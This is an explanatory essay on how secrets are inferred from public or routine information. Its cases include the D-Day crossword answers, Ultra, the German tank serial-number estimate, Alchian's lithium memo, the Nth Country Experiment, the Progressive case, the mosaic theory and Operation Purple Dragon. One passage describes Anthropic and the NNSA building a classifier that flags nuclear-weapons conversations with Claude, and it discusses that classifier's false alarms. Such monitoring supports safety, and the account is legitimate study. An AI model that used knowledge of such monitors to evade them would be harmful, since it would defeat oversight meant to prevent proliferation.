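In the five weeks before the landings, the *Daily Telegraph*, a London newspaper, printed five of the operation's code names as crossword answers. Utah and Omaha, the two American beaches, appeared on 2 May and 22 May, Overlord on 27 May, Mulberry (the artificial harbours) on 30 May and Neptune on 1 June. Officers from MI5, the British security service, questioned the compiler, a headmaster named Leonard Dawe, and decided that he was innocent. The paper had caused similar alarm in August 1942, when "Dieppe" was an answer two days before the Allied raid on that port.

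The run of answers could have been a coincidence. Suppose that each of these five words had a 5% chance of appearing in any one month. The chance of all five appearing in the same month would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. However, nobody had picked out those five words in advance. The invasion had dozens of code names, and a different five might have caused the same alarm. If any five of 20 names would have done so, the chance of at least five appearing in a month is about one in 400. With 50 names, it is about one in ten. Since the words that did appear were among the most important, 20 is probably a better estimate than 50. The 5% is only a guess, but the chance of such a coincidence was clearly much higher than one in three million.

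Espionage is a poor explanation for the code words in the crossword. A spy who had seen BIGOT papers would have gained little by putting "Utah" in a newspaper, because the word does not reveal which beach it stands for. He would also have had to wait for the puzzle to be published.

A third explanation is that the words leaked by accident. Dawe's school had moved from London to Surrey, next to a large camp of American and Canadian soldiers. He used to have pupils fill blank grids with words, then wrote the clues himself. In 1984 a former pupil, Ronald French, said he had picked up the code names from soldiers and put them in the grids. He added that Dawe had later made him burn his notebooks, so there was nothing to check his story against.

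French's story would explain why several code names appeared close together, even if the boys did not know what the words meant. But most assault troops learned their part in the plan only in the second half of May, after they had been sealed in their camps, and "Utah" appeared on 2 May in a puzzle Dawe must have prepared earlier. Someone at the camp would have had to be using the names weeks before ordinary soldiers were supposed to know them. That is possible, but a memory recounted forty years later is weak evidence for it. Some of the answers may have been coincidence and others may have come from gossip, and there is no good way to tell which.

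### Using Ultra without revealing it

Ultra, the intelligence from enemy ciphers broken at Bletchley Park, north of London, was a more valuable secret than the invasion date because the Allies expected to go on using it after the landings. Most of it came from Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher their radio messages. If the Germans realised that the Allies were reading these messages, they could change the machine. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read the U-boats' messages for about ten months.

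Each use of Ultra risked revealing it. Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer in the Secret Intelligence Service, set up Special Liaison Units to control who saw the material in the field. Each was a small team of officers and cipher clerks attached to a major headquarters. The unit received messages from Bletchley Park in its own cipher, and an officer took each one by hand to the commander or one of the few staff authorized to see it. He waited while the recipient read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Because the unit answered to London, a fairly junior officer could refuse to let a general keep a copy.

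Commanders could not repeat the wording of an Ultra message in their own signals, and they had to write any orders based on it so that a captured copy would not reveal the source. Ultra generally went no lower than army headquarters, so a divisional commander might be ordered to move without being told why. Much like the Bigots, people who knew about Ultra were not supposed to go anywhere they might be captured.

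The rules also barred a commander from acting on Ultra alone if doing so would make the Germans wonder how he had known. A brief tactical advantage did not justify the risk. He needed a cover story, usually a second source that the enemy could see. In the Mediterranean, decrypted messages gave the routes of ships supplying the German army in North Africa. Before attacking a ship, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft to fly where the crew would notice it. Survivors could then truthfully report that an aircraft had found them. The pilot generally did not know why he had been sent there.

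This would work only if the aircraft did not find ships too often. If every search found a ship, an officer who compared the number of flights with the number of sinkings could work out that someone was telling the pilots where to look. Some flights therefore had to search areas where there were no ships.

Sometimes there was no time for a reconnaissance flight to hide the use of decrypts. In one much-repeated story, the British sank a convoy from Naples with no plausible explanation for finding it, then radioed congratulations to an imaginary agent in the port, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read. Most historians reject the even better-known story that Churchill let the Luftwaffe destroy Coventry in November 1940 rather than reveal Ultra. Winterbotham's 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* helped to spread it. Decrypts had warned of a large raid without clearly identifying Coventry,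 and Churchill seems to have expected the bombers over London.

A more serious dispute is whether the rules protecting Ultra contributed to the loss of Crete in May 1941. Major General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence, knew from Ultra that German airborne troops were coming, yet he did not strengthen the airfield at Maleme, whose loss decided the battle. His son later argued that Freyberg was not allowed to move troops there on the basis of Ultra alone. Other historians think that he misread a decrypt and was too worried about a landing from the sea.

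Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and later the whole German navy, noticed that Allied ships and aircraft turned up where they should not have, and he asked more than once for a review of Enigma's security. Each time, his experts concluded that the machine was secure. The army's three-rotor version had about 159 million million million possible settings, which they thought was too many for anyone to search. They blamed radar, radio direction-finding and traitors, all real possibilities. Their mistake was to consider a break so unlikely from the start that no plausible number of odd encounters could change their minds.

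About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by early 1945, though most saw only their own part of the work. The public did not learn about Ultra until the 1970s. At the low rate of disclosure that Grimes calculated, a group that size would have had about a 65% chance of at least one disclosure between 1945 and 1974.

### Fortitude

The Germans were bound to see that an invasion was coming, so the Allies gave them false evidence about where it would land. The deception plan, Fortitude, had a northern part that threatened Norway and a southern part that pointed to the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of French coast closest to England. A German officer with a map already had good reasons to expect a landing there, because the crossing was the shortest, fighters from England could stay overhead longest, and the route to Germany was more direct.

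The Allies invented most of an army group for the southern plan, the First United States Army Group, and placed it in south-east England. They gave it a real and famous commander, General George Patton. Signallers sent the radio traffic that its divisions would have produced, and workmen built dummy landing craft in eastern harbours. Double agents, whom the Germans believed to be their own spies, reported seeing its units. The most important was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard with the British code name Garbo, who invented a network of 27 sub-agents that his German controllers believed was real.

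The Allies could conceal their target even when the Germans saw real ships. The fleet that reconnaissance reported around Southampton and Portsmouth on 25 April was strong evidence that an invasion was close, but much weaker evidence that Normandy was the main target, because the Germans would have expected ships there even if Normandy were a diversion. To keep their bombing from revealing the target, the Allied air forces dropped more bombs around the Pas-de-Calais than on Normandy. When the deception staff worried that Exercise Fabius, the rehearsal after Tiger, would give Normandy away, three double agents gave the Germans a misleading account of it.

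Codebreaking let the Allies check whether the Germans believed their deceptions. In late May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that about 80 divisions had gathered in Britain, though the real number was about 50. He expected diversionary landings in several places, including Normandy, and then the main attack across the Strait of Dover. Oshima reported this to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans could read.

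Fortitude continued after the landings. On 9 June Garbo told his controllers that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans kept most of their Fifteenth Army near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much credit he deserves, since Hitler had thought the Pas-de-Calais the most likely target before Garbo said anything. Fortitude probably did more to preserve that mistaken belief than to create it. The Allies also had to avoid revealing the truth by accident. Before the invasion, Britain had stopped foreign diplomats from travelling or sending uncensored messages, and ministers wanted to lift the ban soon after the landings. Eisenhower objected because the Germans could infer from the lifting of the ban that no second landing was coming.

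### Counting tanks from their serial numbers

The Allies also had to guess what the Germans were hiding, including how many tanks they were building. German factories stamped serial numbers on tanks and on parts such as gearboxes, mostly in order of production. From early 1943, economists at the American embassy in London collected these numbers from captured and wrecked equipment and used them to estimate production.

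Suppose that a factory has numbered its tanks from 1 to *N*, and that the Allies have captured *k* of them, the highest of which has the number *m*. There must be at least *m* tanks. To estimate how many more there are, consider the gaps between the captured numbers. Of the numbers from 1 to *m*, the Allies have seen *k* and have not seen the other *m* − *k*. The unseen numbers lie in *k* gaps, one below each captured number, so the average gap is

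(*m* − *k*)/*k* = *m*/*k* − 1.

If every tank was equally likely to fall into Allied hands, the gap between the highest captured number and *N* should on average be as long as the rest. Adding it to *m* gives

*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

With four captured tanks and a highest number of 60, the average gap is 60/4 − 1 = 14, and the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74 tanks. Over many random samples of *k* tanks from a total of *N*, the mean highest number is *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Setting this mean equal to the observed highest number *m* and solving for *N* gives the same formula, *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

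An estimate from four tanks is imprecise. If the factory had made 74, estimates from random samples of four would typically be wrong by about 15. If it had made 125, the highest of four numbers would still be 60 or less about one time in 20. With 20 captured tanks and a true total of 74, the typical error would fall to about three.

To find monthly output, analysts could estimate the total at two dates and subtract. Two economists from the project, Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, compared such estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry in a 1947 article, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*. Their figures for tanks built in a month were:

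| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates, based on sources such as agents' reports and prisoner interrogations, were too high by a factor of four to eight. The statistical estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and the other two were 10% and 4% too low. Averaging the three rows largely cancels these errors and gives roughly the figures often quoted in popular accounts, an estimate of 246 tanks a month against a true figure of 245. Even without averaging, the statistical estimates were much closer than the conventional estimate of 1,550.

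The method mattered to the Normandy landings because Allied planners did not know whether they would meet a few Panthers or hundreds. The Panther was a new German tank that outmatched the standard American one. The analysts had only two captured Panthers, a very small sample of tank serial numbers, but each tank had dozens of rubber-tyred road wheels, and each wheel carried the number of the mould that had produced it. The analysts used these numbers to estimate how many moulds were in use. They multiplied that estimate by the number of wheels a mould could produce in a month, which they learned from British wheel manufacturers, and divided by the number of wheels on a tank. The result was an estimated output of 270 Panthers in February 1944, far more than the Allies had suspected. The figure in German records was 276.

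The formula assumes that the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. The last assumption can fail in practice. New tanks take time to reach the front, so if the latest 20 of 74 are still on trains, the estimate will centre on 54. Tanks captured from one unit may have left the factory together and have neighbouring numbers, in which case ten of them provide much less information than ten from different battlefields.

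German tank manufacturers received separate blocks of chassis numbers, with unused numbers in between. Treating all the blocks as one series would have added thousands of nonexistent tanks to the count, so the analysts had to work out where each block began and ended. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran in unbroken sequences.

A factory can hide its output much better by scattering its serial numbers than by starting them at an unusual number. If the series begins at 5,001, the spacing between the captured numbers still reveals roughly how long it is. If the factory instead gives its 74 tanks random numbers between 1 and 10,000, the highest of four captured numbers will be about 8,000 on average, and the formula will give an estimate of about 10,000, which reflects the range the factory chose and not the number of tanks. The factory can still trace a faulty gearbox by keeping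 a private list that matches each number to a date, so the protection requires little more than some clerical work.

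## The hydrogen bomb and open sources, 1954–1979

About ten years after Allied economists used captured tanks to estimate German tank production, the American economist Armen Alchian tried to identify a secret ingredient of his own country's hydrogen bomb from a government yearbook and some share prices. Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force. He and his fellow economists knew that the government was developing the bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms as well as by splitting heavy ones, but they did not know which metal it depended on. The candidates included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. When the economists asked Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, he refused to say.

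According to an account quoted in *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014), Alchian spent about ten minutes in RAND's library looking up which companies produced each metal, then telephoned a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had climbed steeply. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. Newhard writes that RAND confiscated and destroyed the memo, though Alchian remembered only putting it away.

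He was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a bomb with lithium in its fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion, code-named Castle Bravo, was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. American officials offered to send radiation specialists to treat the crew but would not disclose what the fallout contained, because they feared that the Soviet Union would learn about the lithium, although it had tested its own bomb containing lithium the previous August.

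### How an event study works

Share prices move all the time, so a rise means little without an estimate of what the shares would have done anyway. Economists call this kind of analysis an event study. Struby's *Explosive returns* rebuilds Alchian's case as a teaching exercise, with prices from the newspapers of the time. It uses January to July 1953 as the estimation period, when the event should not yet have affected the price, and August to December 1953 as the event window, when it might have.

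The estimation period supplies the normal return. In the simplest version this is the share's average weekly percentage change. A fuller version allows for the stock market as a whole by fitting a line to the data:

normal return = *α* + *β* × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Suppose that *α* is −0.5% and *β* is 1.2, which is close to Struby's weekly estimate for the Lithium Corporation. If the market rises 2% in a week, the normal return is −0.5 + 2.4 = 1.9%. If the shares rise 6%, their abnormal return is 4.1 percentage points.

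Adding up the weekly abnormal returns gives a cumulative figure, which the analyst compares with the share's usual wandering. Let *σ* be the typical size of a weekly abnormal return during the estimation period. If the weeks are independent, the typical size of the sum over *n* weeks is *σ*√*n*, and the test statistic is

*t* = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (*σ*√*n*).

When nothing unusual is happening, *t* is above about 2 or below about −2 roughly one time in 20, and researchers conventionally call values outside that range significant. For the Lithium Corporation, *σ* was about 4.5 points a week, so after 16 weeks its shares' cumulative abnormal gain would have had to reach about 2 × 4.5 × √16 = 36 points to count as significant.

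Using the simple average as the normal return, Struby finds that the shares passed this test in mid-November 1953, more than three months before Castle Bravo. They kept passing it into mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November.

The result is fragile, however. If the estimation period ends in June instead of July, the gain is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. When Struby controls for movements in the Dow Jones index, only one week remains significant, although daily prices still show a long run of significant days in late November and early December. The result changes most when he extends the event window to March 1954 and adds the rest of that year to the estimation data. The abnormal returns are then mostly insignificant until late March, after the test.

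The extra data make the test harder to pass because the shares did so well later in 1954. In the weekly model, *α* rises from about −0.5% to +0.5%, and the typical abnormal return grows from about 4.5 points to more than six. But those months include a lithium boom that the bomb helped to cause, so they are a poor guide to normal returns. The earlier baseline is better, though it is biased slightly in Alchian's favor. The shares had been drifting down, so if they had stayed flat for 16 weeks in a flat market, the model would have shown an abnormal gain of about 8 points.

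Looking at four companies instead of one also makes an accidental result more likely. If each has a one-in-20 chance of crossing the line by accident, the chance that at least one does is about 19%.

Newhard looked mainly at the months on either side of Castle Bravo. He left out large companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse, because one metal would hardly have affected their share prices. These are the returns that follow from the prices he collected:

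| Company or index | Metal | January–February 1954 | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | None | +5% | +3% | +43% |

Lithium stands out in every column. Newhard takes this as evidence that private knowledge of the bomb was gradually reaching investors, and he compares this use of share prices to prediction markets, where people bet directly on events.

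### What Alchian could have known

Alchian's recollections of when the price rose do not match the prices printed in newspapers. In one account he recalled that it went from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, that he wrote the memo in January, and that the price stabilised after a successful test in February. In an interview he remembered a rise from $2 to about $10, which he noticed around October. The printed prices show a low of $3.50 in mid-September 1953 and only $5.125 at the end of the year. The shares first passed $13 on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test, and ended the year at $28.75 rather than stabilising. His February date for the test is defensible because the bomb exploded on 28 February Greenwich time.

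Alchian probably kept watching the shares after he withdrew the memo, and later remembered the two periods as one. By the end of January the shares stood at about $7.60, more than double their September low, a large enough rise for him to have noticed. Or he may have written the memo after the test, which nobody can rule out because no copy survives.

There was also less to infer than the story suggests. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, and it named the Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. An investor reading the *Journal* did not need to know about any particular test, though Newhard fairly argues that few outsiders could have known that Castle Bravo would be the first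 American test of such a bomb. If Alchian's dates are right, RAND suppressed his memo in the same month that a national newspaper printed its conclusion. The memo might still have done some damage, since a foreign reader would have taken a RAND document more seriously than a line in a business article.

The shares could also have risen because of the company's earnings rather than knowledge of the secret. On 30 November 1953 the Lithium Corporation reported a profit of $113,071 for the first nine months of the year, nearly seven times the profit for the same months of 1952. Struby suggests that people who knew about these earnings may have bought shares before the announcement, and there was no effective ban on insider trading then. The government's demand for lithium may have produced some of the profit, in which case the earnings were themselves evidence of the secret. But manufacturers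 were also buying lithium for greases and ceramics, and no official figures showed who was using how much.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose Alchian thought the four metals equally likely to be in the bomb, and that a producer's shares had a 60% chance of soaring if its metal was in the bomb and a 10% chance if it was not. Seeing only the lithium shares soar would raise the probability of lithium from 25% to 82%. If demand for lithium in greases and ceramics gave the lithium shares a 30% chance of soaring even without the bomb, the same observation would raise the probability only to 60%. Alchian's inference was reasonable, but he was more certain than his evidence justified.

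### The Nth Country Experiment

Alchian had identified a single ingredient. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment to see whether physicists with no access to secrets could design a whole bomb. Officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to acquire nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has compiled the surviving records.

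The laboratory began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Selden had studied liquid helium, and none of the three had any training in weapons physics. They could read any unclassified material they could find, including the large literature on explosives and reactors published since 1945. They could also ask Livermore's staff for calculations and experiments, as long as the staff used only published techniques.

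*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains how the laboratory tried to keep its experts from giving anything away. The physicists worked apart from everyone else and communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give them a hint. The staff answered exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. W. J. Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's reports, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the car is pointing the other way.

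The task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". The laboratory never gave a figure for the yield, and told the physicists only that a few such weapons should allow a small nation to have a significant effect on its foreign relations. They thought they could have finished a uranium design like the Hiroshima bomb much sooner, but they chose to imitate the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, partly because the harder problem appealed to them. They submitted the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports.

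No one built the bomb, but in April 1967 the laboratory told the physicists to imagine that it had been tested and gave them results that Livermore's experts had calculated. The committee also held a small party for them, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

It is still unclear how well the bomb would have worked. Government censors removed most of the technical evaluation from Frank, Dobson and colleagues' *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) found from the remaining text that the two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, had disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and considered their confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. He concluded that the only evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told them the explosion would have been "on the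 same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspected a few kilotons at most.

The records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion. Frank told audiences at the time that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice for one of the briefings described the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". Neither document gives a yield, and the notice was an invitation to a talk, not a technical review. Livermore seems to have believed that the bomb would explode but to have doubted that its designers could predict its yield.

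Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment also skipped the most expensive step, making the plutonium. An appendix to the summary report put the cost of the plants at about $60 million, plus another $10 million a year to run them.

The three also had an advantage over the far more experienced scientists at Los Alamos. They knew from the start that a bomb would work, because the United States had shown it at Hiroshima. Quist's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of his study of classification, includes proof of feasibility among the facts a government may want to hide, because it lets other governments start their own programmes with confidence.

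### Born secret

Someone joked that Livermore's briefing on the experiment should be classified "Unclassified–Restricted Data". The briefing was legally secret, although every source behind it was public. The physicists had needed high-level clearances before they began because what they wrote might be secret, even though they were supposed to avoid reading secrets.

This follows from the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear materials that can fuel them, or on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most other information becomes secret only after an official decides that disclosing it could damage national security, but Quist points out that the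 act itself classifies any nuclear information that meets its definition. The information's source doesn't matter, so a private citizen could in principle create a secret at home.

The government tested this idea in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training and no security clearance, had written an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He read encyclopaedia articles, textbooks and government publications, toured weapons factories with official permission, and interviewed scientists and employees while identifying himself as a journalist. He put the pieces together himself, but his interviews gave him the chance to see how people reacted, which Livermore had carefully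 excluded.

In February a draft reached the Department of Energy, which had taken over responsibility for nuclear weapons. Officials decided it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Its lawyers argued that the information was secret from birth, and also that the government could suppress material from public sources if someone had combined it in a way that would do grave and immediate harm.

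On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication with a preliminary injunction that he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home, and that only a country with large resources could use it. But he thought it might help such a country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would restrict one article. This reasoning gives enormous weight to nuclear war without much attention to how likely the article made it.

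The lawsuit was evidence that Morland was on the right track, as the investigation of "Deadline" had probably been for Cartmill's editor. The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy gave statements to the court. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had disclosed sensitive information in making their case, and the government classified the letter. Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a highly technical weapons report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. The government replied that someone had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren left the injunction in place.

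Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the hydrogen bomb in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, saying the injunction no longer had a secret to protect. It may also have wanted to avoid a ruling, because the appeal judges had heard arguments a few days earlier and could have found the born-secret rule unconstitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, and Morland later corrected part of it.

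No appeal court has decided whether the government can apply the born-secret rule to a private person who works only from public sources. The outcome in 1979 depended less on the law than on how many people could make the same inference. An injunction can stop one author, but it does little to stop another who has read the same encyclopaedia and now knows that the government considers the answer important enough to sue over.

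### The mosaic theory

The government's argument about combining public material is a version of the mosaic theory, which took its name from *Halkin v. Helms*, a case decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1978. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the National Security Agency's interception of international messages, and wanted the agency to say whether it had acquired theirs. Congressional investigators had already made much of the programme public, so the trial judge let part of the case continue, but the appeals court stopped it. The judges wrote that gathering foreign intelligence was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. A foreign service that knew whose messages the agency had acquired, and how those people had sent them, might work out which channels the agency was monitoring and which were safe.

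The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. Two requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records subject to exemptions, to ask for the names of the institutions and scientists involved in MKULTRA. In this CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour, researchers gave some people drugs without their knowledge. The court let the agency withhold the scientists' names as intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions that had not agreed to disclosure, because an observer who knew the institution might be able to identify the scientist. The court held that judges should defer to the Director of Central Intelligence, who knew the wider context that they lacked.

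The current classification rules contain a narrower form of the idea, called classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not reveal and that would itself qualify for classification. For example, a staff list and a travel schedule may each be harmless, but together they could show that every specialist in one kind of weapon is going to the same small airfield.

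The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. If Alchian wrote his memo under RAND's Air Force contract, an official today could probably classify it, though not the share prices in it. The order would not cover Morland's article, because he wrote it for a magazine. The Atomic Energy Act does not contain this limit.

In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen agreed that the mosaic theory was essentially valid, since people do combine harmless facts, but criticised its use in court. A judge can read a document that an agency claims is dangerous in itself. To assess a claim that the document would be dangerous in combination with other facts, the judge would also have to know what those facts were, who held them and what that person could conclude. If the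 agency leaves these details vague, nobody can disprove its claim, and it could make the same claim about almost any record. Pozen found that agencies had pressed the theory harder after 2001, and he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

The government replies that if an agency had to explain publicly how one piece completes the picture, it would reveal the picture to the adversary. It also argues that judges lack the experience to predict what a foreign intelligence service would make of a detail. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington accepted this reasoning when it allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks of September 2001. One of the three judges, David Tatel, dissented because he thought the majority had deferred to a vague explanation.

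Both sides have a point, because the effect of any indicator depends on how likely the adversary already thought the secret was. A document that doubles the odds hardly matters to an adversary who gave the secret one chance in 1,000, but it raises a 50% estimate to 67%. A judge cannot tell which case applies without knowing what the adversary already believes. The agency often does not know that either, though it may have much better grounds for its guess.

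In practice, judges should require the agency to explain the inference. In *Sims* the steps were short and easy to check, because a judge could ask how many scientists at a given university worked on the subject. An agency that cannot describe any such steps, even to a judge in private, probably does not have a particular danger in mind. Judges already read sealed statements in secrecy cases, so the government's objection to public explanations does not justify vague private ones. Its objection that judges lack expertise is harder to answer, but a judge who cannot predict what an intelligence service would conclude can still tell whether the agency has explained how the service would reach that conclusion.

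### Nuclear secrets and language models

The Atomic Energy Act classifies information by subject, regardless of who or what produces it. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates answers to questions, is trained on much of the same open literature that the Livermore physicists read. If it combined that literature into weapon design information, its answer could be Restricted Data even if every document in its training was public. The rule covers nuclear information, not AI research in general, although some people have proposed classifying that too.

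This makes it hard for a company to check its own model, because staff without clearances cannot tell whether an alarming answer is correct and should not be trying to find out. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's experts began testing Claude in a classified setting in April 2024.

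Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration faced a problem similar to Livermore's, because telling Anthropic exactly which answers were dangerous would have revealed secrets. So they gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or history. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second program that reads conversations and flags those that look worrying.

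In August 2025 Anthropic announced the result in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, which reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. On artificial conversations, it caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic had also begun using it on real conversations with Claude, where it flagged some harmless ones, including discussions of news from the Middle East.

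False alarms matter more here than you might expect from the 96%, because very few people ask a chatbot about building nuclear weapons. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is worrying, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, an error rate too low to show up reliably in a few hundred test cases. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the ten worrying ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to read roughly 100 flagged conversations for each worrying one.

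## Operation Purple Dragon and the operations security process

Agencies that invoke the mosaic theory rarely know what an adversary has already inferred, but in 1966 American commanders in the Pacific knew at least part of it, because the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting enemy warnings of American air strikes. The inquiry that followed, Operation Purple Dragon, looked for the routine acts that were giving the strikes away. Its method became the standard American procedure for protecting operations from inference.

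The United States was running two bombing campaigns in Vietnam. Fighter-bombers attacked the North in Rolling Thunder, and B-52s, at first flying only from Guam, attacked communist forces in the South in Arc Light. By the summer of 1966, troops who searched the areas the B-52s had bombed were finding fewer casualties than planners expected. Between January and September of that year, the United States lost 228 aircraft on missions against the North, according to Station HYPO, a website on the history of naval codebreaking.

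The first evidence of a warning came from short, formulaic Morse messages between Chinese forces in North Vietnam and a party whose name remains censored. Leigh Sawyer, who ran the NSA branch that monitored them, suspected they concerned American operations, and her analysts found that they closely matched planned Rolling Thunder missions over the country's north-east. When the United States suspended the bombing from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966, the messages stopped. By early 1966 the analysts had apparently linked them to 80% to 90% of all Rolling Thunder missions, according to NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified but heavily censored history. Sawyer recalled that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, slammed his fist on the desk at her briefing and shouted, "Goddam it, we've been penetrated!"

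Wheeler seems to have had spies or broken ciphers in mind. But officials doubted that the enemy could read the best American ciphers, or had enough spies to learn of every operation in advance. They concluded that American forces were probably giving the information away themselves.

NSA also found that North Vietnamese stations were warning of 34% of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. The round trip from Guam took 12 to 14 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the bombs fell roughly six or seven hours after take-off. A Russian trawler off the end of the runways watched the bombers take off throughout the war, but some of the information must have got out before they left the ground.

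### Following a mission from start to finish

The armed services already listened to their own radio traffic for security lapses, but they could not monitor everything and found lapses only after the fact. From 1965 they also tried studying whole operations. *REMEMBERING THE LESSONS*, an NSA article, describes a joint team that examined the communications of all three services involved in the B-52 missions from Guam. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, asked for another such study in mid-1966 and was dissatisfied with how the services carried it out.

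The services brought their communications security specialists into Purple Dragon while still planning the inquiry and gave them all the information they needed, according to *WORKING AGAINST THE TIDE*, a 1970 NSA history. The specialists needed this access because someone who does not know a secret cannot judge which indicators point to it. If need-to-know rules had kept them out, the plans would have seemed safer, but nobody would have found the indicators.

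The survey teams began in December 1966 with little guidance. They decided to put themselves "in the position of the adversary" and follow each operation from its conception until after it ended. They read the orders and the radio instructions, interviewed the people involved and watched missions. They assumed that a small, dull detail was at least as likely to help the enemy as a major part of the plan.

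One mundane detail was the paperwork for air traffic control. Under international rules, a flight crossing from one control centre's zone to another's had to file a flight plan, give the next centre its time and place of entry, and reserve an altitude for its path through that zone. The next centre then published a notice to airmen giving the altitude, the route, and the times and places of entry and exit, and broadcast it to all the neighbouring centres. The notices kept other aircraft away from the bombers, but they also gave advance warning that the bombers were coming.

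The teams found a different weakness in the flights of reconnaissance drones over North Vietnam. Aircraft from Bien Hoa released the drones over Laos or the Gulf of Tonkin, and helicopters from Da Nang recovered them. Headquarters set up an enciphered teletype between the two bases within a week of hearing about the problem, which suggests that the bases had been coordinating flights over an insecure link. Signs of a coming Rolling Thunder strike included refuelling tankers that took off hours ahead and circled in predictable orbits, according to *Hacker History of OPSEC* on the security blog flyingpenguin.

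Prisoners and captured documents later showed how the enemy had predicted operations. Enemy listeners inferred where South Vietnamese units were going from their requests for food. Certain reconnaissance aircraft over a district meant that B-52s would probably follow. One North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel said the gaps between American ground operations were so regular that he could estimate how likely the next one was from the time since the last.

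### How much the changes helped

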